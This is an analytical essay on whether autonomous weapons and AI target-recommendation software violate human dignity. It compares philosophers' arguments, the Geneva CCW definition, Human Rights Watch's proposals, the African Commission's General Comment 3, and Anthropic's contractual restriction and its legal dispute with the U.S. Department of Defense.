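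Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, accepts the criticism but still thinks that autonomous weapons violate dignity. She considers three ways of comparing them with other weapons. All killing in war might violate dignity, or only killing with weapons that cause extreme suffering or humiliation, such as chemical weapons. Or death by algorithm might be special, because a machine can't value the life it takes. She finds it unclear which is right, and this is one reason she advises against relying on dignity alone. She supports a ban mainly because she thinks machines can't reliably tell civilians from fighters.

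The four agree on the criticism but on little else. Sharkey can say that an autonomous weapon wrongs a lawful target, although a chemical weapon would wrong him too. Zając and Heller think a lawful target has no serious complaint if the strike itself is lawful. Heller supports the weapons, but says he would join the campaign against them if they could never obey the law better than soldiers do. Pop would rather nobody used the word "dignity" in this debate until people agree on what it means.

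An argument condemns too much only if some of what it condemns is clearly acceptable. Signature strikes are a weak counterexample because many people already object to them. Artillery fire on uniformed troops is a better one, since nearly everyone who isn't a pacifist accepts it. The data-point argument seems to condemn it. The who-decides reading need not, if a commander who shells a trench has made a decision about the soldiers in it. But reconnaissance by fire, in which troops shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone reacts, is still a problem for that reading, because nobody has judged anything about the person who may be hit. Defenders of the reading must either condemn the practice or ask for less judgement than the reading seemed to require.

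### Systematic killing by people

Renic and Schwarz see autonomous weapons as continuing a long history of systematic killing by humans, in which people sort others into a category and then methodically kill them. During the Boer War, the British organised drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot, and counted the "bag" each week. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead, and their soldiers came to treat anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a possible enemy. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons reproduce some of the methods from this history and speed them up, but they don't equate the weapons with the worst of it, which includes genocide.

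To explain how ordinary people take part, they draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who argued that people kill more readily when an authority approves, when routine leaves them few occasions to ask moral questions, and when they stop seeing the victims as human. All three conditions can exist without a computer. An official who approves a dozen signature strikes a month has approval from above, follows a routine, and sees the targets as a category rather than as people.

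This gives Renic and Schwarz a good account of what was wrong with many signature strikes, but it means giving up most of the claim that machines are special. If the wrong is systematic killing, a treaty against autonomous weapons would not cover the human versions, and armies would need rules against body counts and loose signatures just as urgently. Much of their argument also rests on a prediction that such systems weaken restraint and lead to more wrongful deaths. That prediction gives little reason to object when an otherwise restrained army kills a lawful target with a single accurate strike.

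They still maintain that humans deserve to be free from attack by systems that "lack the capacity to properly assess and weigh their moral worth". They concede that human systems constantly fail to do this, but say an autonomous weapon cannot do it at all. The best reason an unused capacity should matter to the person who dies is probably that people who have stopped thinking can start again. If a system marks 1,000 people for separate strikes and crews refuse one strike in 50, 20 people live who would have died if a machine had carried out every strike. But those 20 live because someone could still decide about them, and it would make no difference to them if a machine carried out the other 980 strikes.

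### Whether it matters in itself that a machine replaces human judgement

Schwarz and Renic (2025) replied to Heller in the Harvard National Security Journal with *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They also wrote the earlier article, so the reply is not independent support for it. They accept that a soldier engaged in reconnaissance by fire doesn't know whom he might kill, but argue that he understands what a human target is and what it means to kill one. Armies have always relied on that understanding in his role, and it is lost when a machine takes over. Schwarz and Renic think this matters even if, as Heller insists, machines don't really decide anything.

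Their reply depends on the who-decides reading. If the wrong is the loss of human judgement, a machine that only carries out someone's judgement about a particular person, as Heyns's robot does, need not commit it, but a human who approves names without judging them does. Schwarz and Renic appear to accept that a human can commit this wrong. They cite a report that operators using Maven's targeting software could approve up to 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. They describe this approval as a mechanised task, even though a human performs it.

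The defence of reconnaissance by fire also excuses too much. If it is enough that the soldier understands killing in general, then the officials who approved signature strikes were blameless in this respect, and so is a commander who releases an autonomous weapon with a sense of the gravity of killing. Schwarz and Renic would reply that the commander's understanding is absent at the moment of the attack. But a soldier who fires into a hedge sees only the hedge, so he has no particular person in view to understand. Their position is more plausible if human understanding is necessary but not sufficient. A human must then be present to judge, but he can still fail to do so in the ways their earlier work on systematic killing describes.

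Heller responds by asking how human understanding is supposed to restrain anyone. He thinks human beings cause war's barbarity. He sees targeting software as helping officers if it identifies lawful targets more accurately than they could alone, and he treats the effect of tools like Lavender as a question for evidence. People also disregard good recommendations from machines, so he would want humans out of the loop wherever the machine had proved reliable.

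This is a fair challenge to anyone who predicts that human judgement will make war less brutal. It doesn't answer the claim that a target is owed human judgement, as a defendant is owed the judgement of a juror. Heller finds it ethically problematic to reject weapons that would kill fewer civilians, and he may be right, but the target could still be wronged even if saving civilians outweighs that wrong.

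### A standard of basic respect

The philosopher Leonard Kahn (not the Kahn who studied the West Point cadets) tries to say what dignity requires without banning anything in advance. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (Kahn, 2022) argues that an action in a just war shows basic respect if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes fighters from other people, does not target those other people, and keeps incidental harm to them to a minimum. A machine meets this standard if it acts as a responsible soldier would. In 2022, Kahn expected machines to outperform well-trained soldiers in few if any settings, and he left open whether later machines would.

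Kahn imagines an officer who has to capture a position and whose only available soldiers are likely to attack civilians. The officer also has autonomous weapons that can reliably tell civilians from fighters. Kahn concludes that dignity permits the officer to use the machines, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent atrocities against civilians.

Kahn grants, for the sake of argument, that using the machines expresses contempt for the enemy soldiers. He gives the example of a university that has to clear disease-carrying vermin from a derelict building. Sending a robot to kill the vermin seems no worse than sending workers, and many people feel that sending a robot to kill humans treats them like vermin. But he classes such contempt as a violation of non-basic dignity. He gives priority to preventing violations of basic dignity, such as torture and enslavement, which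 damage a person's ability to direct their own life.

That ranking is open to doubt. The Geneva Conventions forbid armies to expose prisoners of war to insults and public curiosity, even if a humiliating parade would save civilians. Kahn could say that a parade damages basic dignity after all, but then he would have to explain why the contempt in killing by machine does not.

By Kahn's standard, a signature strike is wrong when the signature is too loose to distinguish fighters from farmers, and may be acceptable otherwise. The standard is the same whether a person or software does the matching. A lawful and accurate strike will usually meet Kahn's conditions, which leaves a lawful target only the contempt to object to.

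Kahn traces that worry to machines determining whom to target without human involvement. His vermin example fits this better than a worry about who does the killing, because the university decides to clear the building and the robot finds the rats, so nobody has decided anything about a particular rat.

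## Where the Geneva treaty text and Anthropic's rules draw the line

The treaty text from diplomats in Geneva and the rules of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, both single out weapons that choose a target and attack it with no human involved. Neither restricts software that recommends targets to an officer. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wants human control over both the choice of target and the attack.

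### The Geneva definition

States hold the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The states' working definition of an autonomous weapon is a system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in these tasks.

Lavender falls outside this definition because an officer approves each name and a pilot drops the bomb. Only whether a human intervenes matters, so an officer who just listens for a male voice counts as intervening as much as a major who spends an afternoon on the file. Heyns's robot is harder to place because it identifies and attacks the commander by itself, but an officer selected him. If that counts as human intervention in selecting the target, the robot falls outside the definition too.

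On this reading, the definition matches the view that a killing violates dignity only if a machine both picks the person and kills him. One could defend this view by saying that dignity requires at least one human act aimed at the particular person who dies. The officer who sends the robot does this, and so does the officer who approves a name in 20 seconds, but nobody does when a drone finds and kills people in an area by itself. However, an act can be aimed at someone and still take no account of him, as when a judge signs a search warrant without reading it.

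The diplomats probably left the software out for more ordinary reasons. Their treaty deals with weapons, and they began discussing autonomous ones in 2014, ten years before the reports about Lavender. So the omission doesn't show that they considered nomination and found it harmless.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a SIPRI comparison (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, listing targets and choosing how to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase, whereas decision-support systems can contribute to several. An army uses force in the third phase, but the decision to use it can be made earlier, when staff set the goals or list the targets. A treaty about weapons can therefore cover every machine that attacks people without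 covering the decision-support systems that help determine who is killed.

Blanchard and Bruun also point out that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies someone can kill him immediately, while a mistake by decision-support software does harm only if humans act on it. That is a good reason to regulate the weapons first, but it concerns mistakes, and the comparison leaves ethical questions aside. The extra human step also protects nobody if the officer becomes what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver".

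They set out three options for governments: add decision-support systems to the existing talks on weapons, start separate talks, or have no dedicated process. They think the similarities and differences between the technologies could justify any of these. Adding decision-support systems to the Geneva talks would at least let the same diplomats consider both ways of choosing a victim. But the CCW works by consensus, and its members have already struggled to agree about weapons alone.

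### Bans on weapons that target people

Dignity matters more in the arguments for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) lists it among six human rights obligations and principles that autonomous weapons would infringe. Its dignity objection combines the data-point argument with the claim that machines can't understand the value of a life.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. The ICRC has recommended a ban on the second kind since 2021, and Stop Killer Robots also supports one. Human Rights Watch argues that weapons that target people would find them through proxies such as weight, heat or sound, and it calls this digital dehumanisation. By that standard, a pressure mine also dehumanises its victim, because it responds to weight.

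The who-decides reading supports most of this ban. When a weapon attacks anything with a human heat signature, nobody judges the person it kills. But the ban would also cover Heyns's robot, as would the rule Sauer proposes for Germany. Campaigners would need the who-kills reading to object to that robot on grounds of dignity, though they could instead defend the ban as a precaution.

It is also odd to object to a profile only when it is built into a weapon, because the officers who relied on Lavender's scores treated people as sets of proxies too.

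The treaty that Human Rights Watch proposes might cover such cases in another way, through a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The obligation would regulate conduct rather than particular systems, so that it could cover technologies nobody has foreseen. If an officer approves a man's name without reading it, the strike on him is a use of force that arguably nobody meaningfully controlled. But the proposed treaty is about autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch describes as firing without a human operator's approval or review. A government that required approvals could reply that the treaty did not apply to its software.

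The Holy See, which takes part in the Geneva talks as a state, has also argued from dignity. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He added that human dignity depends on keeping proper human control over the choices AI programs make. His argument is about who decides, and it is broad enough to cover a program that chooses names for an officer.

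### What the November conference decided

Midway through the CCW's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to try to finish in a year. But one state can block any decision that requires consensus.

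Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed to understand, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included a promise to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding.

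The working definition is therefore not law. An army that sent a drone to hunt people within an area would have to follow the existing law of war, but the CCW has no rule against the drone itself.

The late-night arguments were about whether to have new rules, and hardly about where to draw the line. Løvold records no proposal to cover software that nominates people as targets. When Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, criticised the outcome, she cited "AI in the targeting cycle" as an example of technology that armies were already using, not as something the conference had tried to regulate.

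Human Rights Watch had already called for negotiations in a forum that decides by vote, and Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to negotiate elsewhere. A treaty written without Russia and the United States could go further than anything they would accept. It could even cover nomination, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

### General Comment 3, which covers both steps

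Africa already has a rule that covers nomination. The African Commission interprets the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which nearly every African state has ratified. In 2015 it adopted General Comment 3, the document on the right to life that Heyns drew on for his idea of a dignified life. The comment requires meaningful human control over any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force.

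Because of the word "or", the rule applies both to software that selects people for a pilot to bomb and to a robot that kills a man whom an officer selected. It allows both if the human control is meaningful. The major's strike on the mortar commander would meet that condition, and Heyns thought that his robot might. Officers who adopted Lavender's lists without looking at the evidence would not meet it.

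This is close to what someone who accepts the who-decides reading would want. It requires human control separately for the choice of whom to attack, and it does not rule out machines that carry out a choice a human has really made. Requiring control over the use of force as well goes a little further, but that is easy to justify on other grounds, since the man may surrender before the robot reaches him.

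The comment guides the interpretation of the Charter but doesn't bind states as a treaty does, and the armies best known for using AI to find targets are not African. The requirement also appears in a passage about new weapons technologies, so a government could argue that it doesn't cover a database that ranks people. The larger problem is the word "meaningful", because a government that gives its officers 20 seconds per name could claim to comply unless somebody spells out what an officer must know and be able to refuse.

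The UN Human Rights Committee took a narrower approach in General Comment 36, its comment on the right to life, which Human Rights Watch cites. It said that states should not develop autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless they establish that using such weapons conforms with the right to life. This recommendation concerns weapons, though an officer who approves a man's death without reading his file may also lack compassion and judgment.

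### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare began as a term in its contracts with the U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of them but kept two, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

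On 26 February 2026, the company's chief executive published its reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that supplying them would endanger American troops and civilians. Without proper oversight, he wrote, nobody could rely on such weapons to exercise the critical judgement of trained soldiers, and the necessary guardrails did not exist. But he called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical too, and offered to help the department make them more reliable.

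Dignity was not among these reasons. The remark about critical judgement comes closest, but Amodei worried that machines would judge badly, not that the people they kill are owed a human's judgement. Improving the machines, as he offered to do, would not answer the dignity objection. He objected to mass surveillance on different grounds, calling it incompatible with democratic values, and better software would not change that. In an essay the month before, he had also called for "bright red lines" to prevent governments from abusing AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. That concern is about state power, and it would apply even if the weapons killed only lawful targets.

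Fourteen scholars who supported Anthropic in court wrote that they opposed autonomous weapons on principle, while Anthropic's position rested on the current limits of the technology (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). They invoked dignity mainly against surveillance. Their argument against the weapons was that in a just war a human must judge in each case whether the force is proportionate and whether it spares civilians, and that this judgement is not "mere pattern matching". Their principle goes further than the contract term they were defending, because an officer who approves a pattern-matching program's output without reading it hasn't made that judgement either.

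A line based on reliability should move as machines become more reliable, and Amodei seems to have intended this. Rosert and Sauer saw the same "expiration date" in the argument from distinction.

The department's leaders objected to a supplier setting limits on the armed forces, and they did not discuss what a target is owed either. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose and accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions if the department called them in real time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

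### What Anthropic still allowed

Amodei wrote that the armed forces already used Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The Arms Control Association reports that Claude had been part of the Maven targeting system since late 2024, and that commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets that met certain criteria, such as being radar stations.

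On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The United States and Israel began striking Iran the next day. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that U.S. Central Command used Claude during the strikes for "target identification" and other tasks. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to recommend hundreds of targets, rank them and evaluate whether attacking them was legal.

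The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, citing the Washington Post, reports that 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. This figure doesn't show how carefully officers reviewed the targets, because staff may have prepared many of them long before the war. It is also unclear how many were people. But Defense One (2026) warns that the Pentagon's push for speed could outpace its planners' ability to validate the data.

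Nothing in these reports clearly conflicts with Anthropic's two exclusions. But if the dignity objection is about who decides, recommending a person for a strike can matter as much as firing. Whether Claude's recommendations wronged anyone would depend on what the officers did with them.

The same is true of reliability. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. Officers who catch nine out of ten mistakes let five through, while officers who catch one in ten let 45 through, which is barely better than letting the model fire by itself. So if a model is too unreliable to attack people unaided, it is also too unreliable to recommend targets to officers who approve nearly everything. Anthropic's distinction makes sense on the company's own grounds only if the officers review the recommendations properly.

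The court found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them through the technology or see how the department was using the model.

### The dispute in court

In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The label shuts a company out of sensitive military contracts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation reasonable and worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during important operations.

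Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The litigation concerns how the government may treat a supplier, so a final victory for either side would not settle whether an autonomous weapon wrongs the person it kills.

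### A line at engagement

The best argument for drawing the line at engagement is clarity. An inspector can test whether a weapon waits for a human order before it attacks, but no comparable test shows whether an officer has thought about the man on the screen. Planting known civilians' names among the nominations to see whether officers reject them would help only if an army ran the test on its own officers and let outsiders see the results. Drawing the line at engagement also permits a great deal of useful software. Databases, maps and forecasts influence whom an army attacks, so a rule against machines influencing that choice would prohibit nearly all of them.

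The line is somewhat harder to check than this suggests. A drone that needs human permission to attack may require only a software update to attack without it, and armies don't usually show foreign inspectors their code. Anthropic could not even check what its customer was doing. Still, it is easier to find out whether a person gave an order than whether they thought about it.

The argument against the line is that it permits killings that the who-decides reading condemns. The rules also differ over cases that seem alike from the target's point of view:

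| Rule | A drone hunts people within an area | A robot kills a commander an officer chose | A pilot bombs a man an officer approved unread | A pilot bombs a man whose file an officer studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva working definition | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| General Comment 3 | Fails without meaningful control | May pass | Fails | Passes |
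| Anthropic's exclusion | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Suppose an army can either have an officer study one man's file for a day and then send a robot to kill him, or have an officer approve a target every 45 seconds for pilots to bomb. A ban on weapons that target people rules out the robot and permits the approvals. If dignity depends on who decides, the ban should do the reverse. An army that wants speed could also comply easily by adding a person who presses a button. Villar's criticism of treating target recommendations as mere support raises a similar worry.

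Dignity could still indirectly justify drawing the line at engagement. Countries set a voting age because maturity is hard to measure, while age is easy to check and usually goes with maturity. Similarly, a treaty could require a human order because a person who gives an order to kill has usually thought about it. That assumption was reasonable when officers spent days building a case against each target. It is much less reasonable when software supplies the names and officers sign off on them in seconds. A treaty that draws the line at engagement would therefore need a separate rule about nomination, along the lines of General Comment 3, with a minimum standard for what the approving officer must read.
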